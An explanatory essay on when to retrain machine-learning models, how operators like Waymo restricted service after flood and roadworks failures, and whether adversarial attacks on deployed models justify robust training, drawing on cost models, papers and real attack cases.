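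The bound is loose because of a shortcut in its proof. The benefit of retraining is at most L multiplied by the age difference between the old and new models and by how long the new model stays in use. Regol and colleagues let both lengths of time be as large as the whole remaining horizon. But a company that waits for newer data has less time left to benefit from it, so the true maximum is about a quarter as large. In the example, L would have to be at least 0.0024 for one retraining to be worthwhile.

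When retraining is very cheap, the bound can also be slightly too strict, because its proof is off by one period. For example, the large bank handles a million payments a day, and each error costs $5. If a month's newer data lowered its error rate by 0.1 percentage points, each $20,000 retraining would save $150,000 in its first month alone. The bank should then retrain in all 12 months, but the formula gives a maximum of 11.

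An operator can still use the formula to quickly rule out retraining when retraining is very expensive. They can estimate L by training models on successive past months and comparing them on the same later data. When Regol and colleagues did this for an artificial dataset, the bound ruled out retraining for any α above 0.96. The best schedule, chosen with perfect knowledge of the future, included no retraining once α reached about 0.5.

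### Choosing the moment

Operators can't know future error rates, so they need a rule for deciding when to retrain. A common one is a drift alarm, a statistical test that triggers retraining when the inputs, the labels or the model's errors change significantly. Drift alarms don't account for what retraining costs or whether the change matters to the model's users.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a property firm whose model prices all kinds of homes but whose customers ask only about mansions. If the price of studio flats changes, a drift alarm may go off, but retraining would do little for these customers. The paper's method, CARA, estimates a "staleness cost" by giving more weight to the model's errors on cases similar to those customers ask about. It then subtracts the same measure calculated on the model's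 original training data, because retraining can't fix errors caused by customers asking harder questions.

CARA has three versions. One retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, one when the accumulated staleness cost passes a threshold, and one at fixed intervals. For each, the operator picks the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis found that CARA was more accurate than drift alarms on real data and retrained fewer times.

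Regol and colleagues developed a rival method, UPF, which forecasts error rates directly. It fits a simple regression to the results of a few past models, using when each model was trained, when it was tested and how much the inputs had shifted. It uses this regression to estimate a range of future costs for retraining now and for keeping the old model, then chooses the option with the lower cost at the 95th percentile, a fairly pessimistic point in each range.

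The methods were tested on seven datasets, over eight periods and a range of retraining costs. The table shows the total cost of errors and retraining, summarised over that range. Only figures in the same row are comparable. "Perfect foresight" is the retraining schedule with the lowest total cost, chosen with knowledge of all future error rates.

| Dataset | UPF | Best version of CARA | Best drift alarm | Perfect foresight |
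|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 | 2.810 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.635 | 2.230 |
| Fake reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1298 | 0.1275 |
| Critics' game reviews | 0.3189 | 0.3202 | 0.3217 | 0.3170 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.050 | 3.753 | 3.737 | 2.497 |
| Artificial data with X-shift | 0.3829 | 0.3841 | 0.3893 | 0.3724 |
| Artificial data with concept shift | 0.0668 | 0.0726 | 0.0753 | 0.0627 |

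According to the paper's abstract, UPF beat the other methods on all seven datasets, but CARA did slightly better on flight delays. On three other datasets, UPF's advantage over the next best method was less than half a percent. Its advantage was large only on wildlife photographs, at 18%, and Regol and colleagues ran three trials on that dataset but ten on each of the others. Retraining at fixed intervals, the simplest policy, cost between 2% and 23% more than UPF.

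Drift alarms did relatively well when retraining was cheap. On the electricity data with α at 0.1, one alarm retrained about 1.2 times on average and reached 72% accuracy, while CARA's threshold version retrained only 0.3 times and reached 66%. UPF retrained 2.5 times and reached 75%, but the best schedule, chosen with perfect foresight, retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. With α at 0.9, the best schedule never retrained, so the alarm's retraining wasted money. CARA never retrained either, yet its listed cost is 2.78, compared with 2.68 for the best schedule. Two schedules that never retrain should cost the same, so differences of this size may be noise.

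With the same α of 0.1, the company in the worked example should never have retrained. Newer data helped far more on the electricity market, so an operator should measure L on its own records before choosing an algorithm. A precise estimate of α seems less important. On the game reviews, UPF's total cost rose by more than 1% only when Regol and colleagues misstated α by a large amount, and overestimates did more harm than underestimates.

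### Waymo's limits after a flood

An operator that can't improve the model quickly can stop using it in the conditions where it fails. This is worthwhile if

(share of cases in those conditions that are exposed) × s₀ × cₓ > value of handling one case there

Suppose a driverless taxi earns $5 per trip, fails to stop at one in ten of the floods it meets, and causes $100,000 of damage each time it drives into one. The operator should suspend service once more than one trip in 2,000 would meet a flood. Trips might meet floods that often during a storm but not on a dry day, so the operator needs a good forecast to avoid losing a lot of business.

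Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relied heavily on such limits in 2026. On 20 April, one of its cars, with nobody inside, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio (Claims Journal, 2026).

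The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar all 3,791 affected cars from driving at times and in places where fast roads were more likely to flood. Four days later it decided on a recall, which for software means reporting the defect and fixing it without bringing the cars to a garage. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy.

Waymo introduced the limits quickly, but keeping them was expensive. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported on 13 May that Waymo expected to resume service in San Antonio that week, but riders had to wait until September, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). The pause lasted nearly five months.

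Waymo's filing gives no figure for lost fares. Government Technology reports that the San Antonio fleet has dozens of cars. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reports that Waymo was providing about 500,000 trips a week across all its cities, or about 130 per car. If San Antonio had 50 cars as busy as the rest, Waymo lost about 130,000 trips during the pause, which is about two days of trips for the whole company. That estimate is probably too high, because service in San Antonio had begun only in February.

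The limits didn't keep every car out of floods. On 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo halted service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston, while service in San Antonio was still suspended (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week. In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and blocked traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

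### Fixing one case at a time

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is a better test of whether an operator can deal with failures as they arise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the early history. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at recognising closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

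The new software recognised construction zones better, prioritised them over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also enabled its remote staff to help more. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three cars entered a coned-off construction zone on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (Tiền Phong).

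California's vehicle regulator then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that this could change routes, lengthen rides and affect their price. In a 2023 comparison described in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025), a Waymo car that avoided freeways took nearly 55 minutes to cross the Phoenix area, while a Tesla that used them took about 26.

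Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes and still had no final remedy. The other followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Tiền Phong reports that the car recognised the officer's signal and stopped, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

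Waymo's earlier fix for cars that passed stopped school buses may not have fully worked either. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix in November 2025. NHTSA is investigating whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has since improved the cars' behaviour further and has received no citations since March 2026.

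These records count incidents but not how often cars encountered a closed lane or a school bus, so they can't show whether the fixes lowered the failure rate. The fleet grew between the two roadworks recalls, and Waymo expanded its Californian service area in August. The 13 entries in the spring also happened on only three dates, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same roadworks. A few months without an incident would therefore have been weak evidence that the June update had worked.

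Waymo's approach arguably limited the harm with tolerable drawbacks. The company could restrict every car within hours, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. But each remedy dealt with situations much like those already seen, and road crews close lanes in many ways. Training and testing on a wide variety of signs, cones and patrol cars before offering freeway rides might have prevented some of the entries into closed lanes.

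But a more robust vision model would not have prevented all of these failures. In San Antonio the car detected the water, and at the junction it interpreted the officer's signal correctly, but both cars then responded wrongly. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries partly to the software prioritising other hazards over the construction zone, and partly to its failure to recognise the zone. Robust training addresses recognition, but to fix the other faults developers have to change the rules or training that determine how the car acts on what it recognises.

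### Does monitoring give enough warning?

Retraining and operating limits depend on someone noticing a problem. Operators can monitor inputs immediately, but they can count errors only when labels arrive.

Monitoring inputs can reveal an X-shift, such as a doubling of a bank's online payments, within hours. But it may miss a concept shift like the gift-card fraud if the thieves buy cards in the same amounts as genuine customers. It can also give false alarms when an unfamiliar group of customers is easy to classify.

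Monitoring errors can catch either kind of shift if the test is sensitive enough. On Regol and colleagues' artificial data with concept shift, four of the six alarm settings had identical total costs, most likely because none of them ever triggered a retraining. But a more sensitive alarm can also trigger unnecessary retraining, which more than doubled one alarm's cost at its more sensitive setting on the artificial data with X-shift.

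Physical hazards can develop before anyone issues a warning. Waymo monitored the weather in Atlanta, but Claims Journal reports that the car reached the flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued an alert about possible flash floods. Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that such alerts were only one of its inputs. Restricting service when floods are forecast can't protect a car from an unexpected flood, so the car also needs to recognise deep water and stop.

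Operators should also keep monitoring after a repair. In the school-bus case, Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded another six. Such outside records are especially useful when the operator's sensors missed the original problem, because the same sensors may miss its return.

### Abstention and human review

A model abstains when it declines to decide a case and passes it to a fallback. For a case that goes to a person, this is worthwhile if

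(chance that the model is wrong) > (cost of review ÷ cost of an error) + (chance that the person is wrong)

Suppose a review costs $3 and an error costs $500. If reviewers never made mistakes, the bank should send them every payment on which the model had more than a 0.6% chance of being wrong. If they get 5% of these payments wrong, the threshold rises to 5.6%. Halving the reviewers' error rate would lower it to 3.1%, while halving the cost of review would lower it only to 5.3%. When errors are expensive, the bank should therefore focus more on its reviewers' accuracy than on their cost.

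If an error costs only $5, even a perfect reviewer is worth $3 only when the model is more than 60% likely to be wrong. A model that chooses the likelier of two answers never has an estimated chance of error above 50%, so the bank would review nothing.

The calculation requires the model to estimate its own chance of error, and distribution shift can make that estimate wrong. A model trained before the gift-card fraud began may estimate the risk on such a payment at 1% when it is 20%, and so approve the payment without a review. Abstention works better when the problem is visible in the input, as with the poor photographs from the Thai eye clinics.

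A shift can also overwhelm the reviewers. If the large bank's model refers 0.5% of its million daily payments and each investigator can check 200 a day, the bank needs 25 investigators. If a sudden change in shopping habits raised the share to 3%, it would need 150. The bank couldn't hire and train the extra investigators in time, so it would have to delay payments or let the model decide cases it would normally refer to investigators.

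Waymo's remote staff have had mixed results. AJC describes a rider in Atlanta whose taxi got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. A customer service agent reversed the car out, but nobody stopped the trip or steered the car away from other floods. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and got stuck again.

Reviewers can also approve the wrong action. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary of news reports, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and then drove on after a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present. One incident doesn't show how often agents make mistakes, but an operator can measure this by adding unmarked cases with known answers to the agents' ordinary work, and should do so before relying on them to catch the model's errors.

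### Where these alternatives fail

Retraining needs labels, so even a cheap retraining can become expensive if the labels arrive late. Suppose a sudden change raises the large bank's error rate from 5% to 8%. At a million payments a day and $5 per error, the extra errors cost $150,000 a day. If labels take a week to arrive and the bank needs three more days to confirm the problem and retrain, it loses $1.5 million before the new model is in use.

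A robust model that halved the increase would save $750,000 over those ten days. If it were 0.1 percentage points less accurate, the additional errors would cost $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. Ignoring development costs, the bank should choose the robust model if it expected more than about 2.4 such changes a year. If labels took three months to arrive, as they easily might for loans, the robust model would save about $7 million per change, and one change every three or four years would justify it.

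The delay is so expensive because the shifts are sudden. If an unmaintained model's error rate rose by the same 3 points evenly over a year, weekly retraining would keep the excess to about 0.1 points despite the late labels. The excess errors would cost about $5,500 a day, and a robust model that halved them would save less than its $5,000 penalty. When change is gradual, the bank would do better to retrain often, as long as each retraining is cheap.

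Dealing with failures after they happen also assumes that the operator can tolerate the first one. Waymo had reason to tighten its limits after an empty car ended up in a creek, which harmed nobody. Government Technology reports that floodwater had already trapped Waymo cars with passengers aboard in Phoenix, including during a September storm that led to a three-day pause. Those passengers were unhurt, but an operator can't count on the first failure being harmless. If a single error can kill, the protection has to be in place before the first exposed input arrives. Operating limits can provide that protection only if someone has foreseen the hazard.

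Abstention only works if there is another safe way to handle the case. A bank can hold a payment for an hour, and a clinic can usually refer a patient. A car at freeway speed has only seconds to respond, and stopping may create a new danger. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car on a quiet street, but not for dozens during an emergency. HeadTopics reports that when a blackout turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

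In such conditions, the operator needs a model that can handle the shift on its own. This is possible only if developers can anticipate the shift well enough to train and test for it, as they can with floods and closed lanes. Robust training offers little protection against a concept shift that nobody can describe, so an operator without a safe fallback should keep the model out of service wherever such a shift could cause serious harm.

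## Which applications face attackers worth hardening against?

Attackers, unlike floods or roadworks, will seek out a model's weaknesses if the reward is worth the effort. Raff and colleagues think that attacking most companies' models is rarely worth it, and that other measures can usually stop the remaining attackers for less than a robust model would cost. They base this partly on their cost model, a special case of the break-even condition, and partly on a review of which attacks are plausible and what happened in some well-known cases.

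### Which attacks are plausible?

The review covers three types of attack. Evasion alters an input, poisoning alters the training data, and inversion queries a trained model to reconstruct its training data or copy the model itself. Raff and colleagues consider each type at three levels of attacker knowledge and label each combination.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
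| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

A "realistic" attack has a reasonable chance of success, and a robust model would be an important defence against it. A "solvable" attack could happen, but other techniques deal with it well. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the company is negligent. An "impractical" attack requires so much inside information that getting it would cost the attacker too much.

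Evasion is the most realistic attack because the attacker only has to submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Inversion requires no more access, but a company can use differential privacy, which adds randomness to the model's answers in a way that provably limits what they reveal about any one person. The US Census Bureau and Google have both used this technique, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Poisoning often failed even in tests that favoured the attacker. A white-box attacker has probably broken into the company's computers already, so a robust model would only be a second line of defence.

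The labels apply to an average company, and Raff and colleagues accept that an "impractical" attack may be a real concern for a particular one. They are also judgements rather than measurements. For each combination, the researchers assigned rough values such as "low" or "large" to the attack rate, the accuracy penalty and the costs, then multiplied the attack rate by the cost of a successful attack. They concluded that the risk from white-box attacks was near zero because the attack rate was near zero, but that doesn't follow when the cost may be high. If one prediction in 100,000 is a successful attack that costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10 per prediction, which would justify spending a lot on robustness.

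### An easier way to do the same harm

Whether an application is worth hardening depends largely on whether the attacker could reach the same goal with less effort. Someone might alter a medical scan so that a model wrongly detects cancer. To do this unnoticed, they would need to get into the hospital's systems, and an intruder with that much access could simply change the patient's record. Similarly, malware authors can disguise their programs with off-the-shelf tools, without studying the model meant to detect them.

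Copying a model can also be more work than building one. Researchers have replicated a commercial translation model for one language pair by collecting its translations. Commercial services cover more than 100 languages, so an attacker would have to repeat the process for about 5,000 pairs, and the result would be no better than the original.

The result of this test depends on who the attacker is. Suppose an insurer uses a model to check scans that clinics submit with their bills. A dishonest clinic can alter the scans it submits without breaking into anything, but it may have no way to change the insurer's records. An operator should therefore apply the test separately to outsiders, customers, suppliers and staff.

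### Malware, tax invoices and spam

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that other writers had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning. Most came from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. They left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts. Three of the eight cases show how much the right remedy can vary.

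Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a model to recognise malicious files and a list of exceptions to prevent false alarms. Outsiders reverse-engineered the product, worked out what the list contained, and found they could get malicious files past the detector by adding harmless material of the same kind, which they reported to the company. Because Cylance sold the product to home users, anyone could study it, and the company could not see or limit their experiments. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust learning was one of the few workable remedies, and it was reportedly part of Cylance's response. A developer can, for instance, build a detector so that adding material to a file never makes the file look safer, which is less demanding than withstanding every possible small change.

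In China, criminals stole $77 million from a government tax office that used facial recognition to validate invoices. They obtained photographs of other people and used deepfakes (realistic fake videos) to imitate a live person responding to the camera. A model trained to withstand small changes to an image would hardly have helped, because the criminals were showing it the right face. Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. If in-person registration cost $50 per business, the stolen money would have paid for about 1.5 million registrations.

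The third case involved Proofpoint, whose spam filter left information in the emails it processed. Researchers used that information to build an imitation of the filter's model, found emails that fooled the imitation, and showed that these also fooled the original. Raff and colleagues think no remedy was needed, because other parts of Proofpoint's detection system still worked. Their evidence is weaker than for the other two cases, since they cite Proofpoint's own response. Their classification of the attack also says both that it would not achieve a real attacker's goals and that a real attacker would have clear reasons to carry it out. Even if they are right about the risk, removing the information from the emails would have been a sensible precaution and would have taken much less work than developing a robust model.

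Across all eight cases, they found robust methods most effective when stolen data has made white-box attacks feasible, or when a company installs its model on customers' devices, where attackers can examine how it works. The first situation could have arisen when a facial recognition company left its training data and code open to anyone. Cylance was in the second, and it faced a white-box evasion attack, which the grid labels impractical. A company that sells its model as part of a product should therefore ignore that label.

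### Barriers around the model

Most of the other remedies make an attack harder or less rewarding without changing how the model learns. An operator can require users to register with a payment card or a cryptographic key before they query the model. Registration works if getting past it is harder or riskier than attacking the model. Extra rules written by people can also help, because their author can check each one for obvious ways around it.

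Such barriers can change whether a robust model is worthwhile. In the bank's example, the robust model only just paid for itself when thieves attacked one payment in a thousand. If a code sent to the customer's phone stopped half of those attacks, the robust model would no longer be worthwhile. But the code would also cost the bank half a cent per payment if it made one customer in a thousand give up on a purchase and each lost purchase cost the bank $5.

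Changing the model frequently limits how long an attack remains useful. Suppose a gang needs 60 days to find a reliable way past a bank's fraud model. If the bank replaces the model every 90 days, the gang has at most 30 days to profit, and with monthly replacement it may never profit. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) similarly argues that attacks are least practical against models that keep changing. But a new model trained on much the same data may make many of the same mistakes, so the bank should test whether old attacks still work before relying on this protection.

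To prevent poisoning, Raff and colleagues recommend attaching a digital signature to each training example and its label. If anyone later changes either, the signature no longer matches. An attacker then has to corrupt the example before someone labels it, or get hired to label data. A company can make it harder for a hired attacker to succeed by having several people label each example, and it can go back to an earlier version of the data if it discovers an attack. A signature doesn't show that the label was right, so if a bank's investigators mistake a fraud for a genuine purchase, the bank will sign the wrong label.

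The last recommendation is to watch for unusual use, in addition to auditing a random sample of predictions. For example, a translation customer who seems to live in France but queries many language pairs, none including French, might be trying to copy the model. These measures all create work for staff and inconvenience honest users, but Raff and colleagues prefer them because an operator can predict their effects more confidently than the benefit of robust training.

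### How do real attackers behave?

Academic attacks often use gradients, which show how a small change in each input affects a model's error. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared this research with security companies' experience and found little sign that criminals use gradients.

One example is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually can't tell which one blocked an attempt. Facebook may also respond to the same post in different ways, for instance by removing it, showing a puzzle to check that the user is human, or waiting. This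 makes it difficult to improve an attack by trial and error. The account doesn't include success rates for attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Such detectors check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's website (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*). In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The rest differed from the training data for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo. Among the pages they checked, this natural shift was about 45 times as common as possible attacks.

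The 100 suspicious pages relied on simple tricks, such as blurring the logo or leaving out the company's name. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades, and they still worked to some degree. Training a detector to resist tiny changes to each pixel would not address a missing logo, although training it on pages with similar alterations might help. The sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would not include attacks that made the detector confidently wrong.

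In a 2021 contest to alter ten phishing pages so that they evaded seven detectors, four teams achieved a perfect score. The winners, a team of two, made only 320 queries to the detectors but took 42 days. The third-placed contestant worked alone, made 608 queries and finished within 12 days. The fourth-placed team automated its attack and made 9,982 queries. A limit on queries would therefore have slowed the automated team most and hardly affected the experts, whose attacks mainly required skilled time.

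Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, because a page altered using gradients may look the same as one altered by guesswork. On a poster about the work, they wrote that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can prove it yet.

Whether attacks succeed matters more to a company choosing a defence than how criminals find them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could replace the gradient calculation with random trial and error. Attackers' lack of gradients is more reassuring where they can't run such trials either. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders can't normally query. It argues that the most practical attacks on these systems are simple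 alterations made without any knowledge of the model, and that most defences against gradient-based attacks use a lot of resources for what they achieve.

### What companies report

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Some had experienced evasion or poisoning, but respondents were more concerned about ordinary security problems, such as controlling who can log in. Those who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often said that the way they used their model made the attack infeasible, which supports the view that most models are poor targets. But only 29% said they knew about attacks on machine learning, so some of the others might not have recognised one.

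Awareness may also affect how much people worry. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. This is weak evidence because they surveyed only 12 people. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. It also reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, although most research concerns evasion. These priorities are nearly the reverse of those in the grid, where evasion is a realistic threat but poisoning is not.

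Public records contain few cases of attacks on machine learning. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, combines earlier reports with new ones and has only 32 security incidents. According to the paper, many of these happened because organisations had ignored good practice in security and privacy, and access controls might have reduced some of the direct attacks. That supports putting ordinary security first.

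Small numbers like these are weak evidence that attacks are rare, because successful attacks are hard to spot and a company that notices one has reasons to keep quiet. If companies noticed and reported only one successful attack in a hundred, 50 successful attacks would have a 60% chance of producing no reports. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues described threats to AI systems as "increasingly exploited in practice", while shared reporting of incidents was still only emerging.

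### Altered traffic signs and commercial cars

Researchers have repeatedly fooled image models with stickers on traffic signs, and news reports have presented this as a danger to driverless cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They used four recent car models from popular brands in the US, each of which shows the driver the signs it detects.

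The researchers reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign from the car, and prepared each using two publicly available models. They tested stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Some cars recognised only one of these, so there were 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. The researchers tried each combination three times on the roof of a car park, in sunshine and at 5 mph.

The attack worked every time in two combinations, both involving the same car's recognition of stop signs, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

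An attacker who can choose a target will care more about the two successes than about the average success rate. Someone could buy or rent each car, test several attacks in private, and use one that works every time on a popular model. The 28 failures are also less certain than they look, because an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too generous because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands.

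They suggest that the cars' memory explains many of the failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if it had been visible for only a second and had then been hidden for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed the whole time the sign is in view. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once. If its chance of success in any one interval is x and there are m intervals, the chances are

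hiding a sign: xᵐ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five intervals, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. The memory therefore protects the car against hiding but makes it more vulnerable to faking. The tests on real cars covered only hiding. When Wang and colleagues applied similar formulas to one published method on a set of research models, they estimated success rates of 12% for hiding and 64% for faking.

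But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the attacks fooled remembered stop signs, and the one car without a memory resisted all six attacks. Differences between the cars' vision models probably matter too, but the manufacturers keep those models secret.

These results show why operators should test the complete system. Testing only the vision model would have overstated the danger of hidden signs and understated the danger of fake ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that the research assumes too much freedom for attackers and too little for defenders. In a real car, the defender can add a memory, a map or a second sensor.

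### Why attacks could become more common

The number of attacks on a model depends partly on how well the company protects everything else. If a bank makes it harder to steal passwords and take over accounts, its fraud model may become the easiest target. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, attacking the models will eventually take the least effort. They therefore recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans, even if most can put it off for now.

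This argument dates from 2023, and AI has since made attacks cheaper. The phishing contest showed that the main cost of a skilled attack was expert time, and in 2026 AI agents can do much of the programming and repeated testing involved. If skilled work costs $800 a day, 12 days' work costs $9,600. A criminal who makes $400 per victim must deceive 24 people to recover that. If an AI agent reduced the skilled work to half a day, one victim would be enough, apart from the cost of running the agent. Many targets that were once too small would then be worth attacking.

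Defenders can use the same tools to test their own models and retrain them more often, so attacks may become cheaper without succeeding more often. But last year's attack rate may not continue, so an operator can estimate what an attack would cost and earn today, then repeat the estimate when either changes. For example, raising the largest payment a model may approve increases the reward for fooling it.

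### Comparing the sectors

The incentive to attack a model depends on the reward for success, the attacker's access to the model, and whether the same attack will work again. The table roughly assesses seven applications, though conditions vary within each one.

| Application | Reward for the attacker | Access to the model | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Money | Test payments, which use up stolen cards | Until the bank notices or changes the model |
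| Malware detection | Money or control of computers | Complete, if the product is on sale | On many customers' computers until an update |
| Content moderation | Small per post | An account, with little feedback | In bulk, unless another layer intervenes |
| Biometric checks | Large if the check protects money | Often a camera or microphone | Once for each stolen identity |
| Medical imaging | Usually small | Difficult for outsiders | Limited |
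| Driving | Rarely any money | Public roads and cars on sale | On every similar car that passes |
| Defence | Military or political advantage | Restricted, but states can steal or capture systems | One success may be enough |

Malware detection has the strongest case for a robust model. The attacker can experiment in private, and a single way to evade detection may work against every customer of the same product. Even months of preparation are worthwhile when the attack can be used on thousands of computers.

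Card fraud comes next. A successful thief profits immediately, but each test payment costs the thief something, and the bank can change its model without telling anyone. A large bank may find robust training worthwhile, particularly if it accounts for which features thieves can change cheaply. A small bank might do better starting with spending limits and codes sent to customers' phones.

Content moderation systems face far more attacks, but most gain the attacker little, and the operator can stop many before a model reads the content. Robust training is most useful for prohibited material that ordinary users post from real accounts, because the earlier checks aren't designed to catch it. If a single post could do serious harm, the low average reward would be a poor guide to whether hardening is worthwhile.

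Whether to harden a biometric check depends on whether the operator can ask for other proof of identity. A bank that recognises customers by their voices can also require a registered phone. Police looking for someone in a crowd can't ask for a second proof, but an attacker who wears a conspicuous pattern to confuse the camera may attract attention. Raff and colleagues make this point about a printed patch worn on a hat. The patch also worked much less well on models other than the one its designers had used.

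Many criminals target hospitals, mostly by locking computer systems and demanding a ransom. Altering scans takes more effort and usually pays less. A hospital therefore has more reason to prepare its imaging models for new scanners and different patients than for attackers, unless someone who supplies the images profits from a wrong diagnosis.

Driving is unusual because the harm from an attack can be far greater than the attacker's reward. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. Few people would profit from making a car miss a stop sign, so attacks should be rare, but a vandal could kill someone. Whether hardening breaks even depends on that harm as well as the attack rate, so it could be worthwhile even if attacks are rare.

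Military systems face the most capable opponents. A state can pay for years of research, steal a model or capture a vehicle that contains one. It may also save an attack until it matters most, so a peacetime audit that finds no attacks would be weak evidence about the attack rate in a war.

### When should robustness be a priority?

Raff and colleagues recommend that an organisation make robustness a priority if it meets any one of three criteria:

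- A successful attack would bring a large reward, as at a bank.
- It supplies machine-learning models that other organisations build into their own products or services.
- It is a government body or supplies one.

Suppliers are on the list because an attacker who compromises one widely used model can reach all the organisations that rely on it. Governments are on it because their opponents include other states, which have the resources to try many kinds of attack at once.

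These criteria apply to organisations, but an organisation may have hundreds of models. A bank's fraud model deserves attention, while its forecast of how many staff a branch will need probably doesn't. Raff and colleagues therefore advise organisations that meet a criterion to first list their models and the plausible attacks on each. They should then make the models at highest risk more robust, preferably with defences designed for the particular problem, and reduce the remaining risk by changing the process around the model. For example, Microsoft could have protected Tay by having someone review the new training data and each updated version before release.

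Few companies may be ready to build robust models. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which only six were prepared to assign staff to the work. An organisation without expertise in robustness can first hire a specialist to assess its models, which costs much less than retraining them all.

Meeting a criterion is a reason to investigate, but another remedy may still be better than a more robust model. The Chinese tax office met two of the three criteria because it was a government body with a great deal of money at stake, yet it needed a better way to check identity.

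## What do safety engineering and the law demand when lives are at stake?

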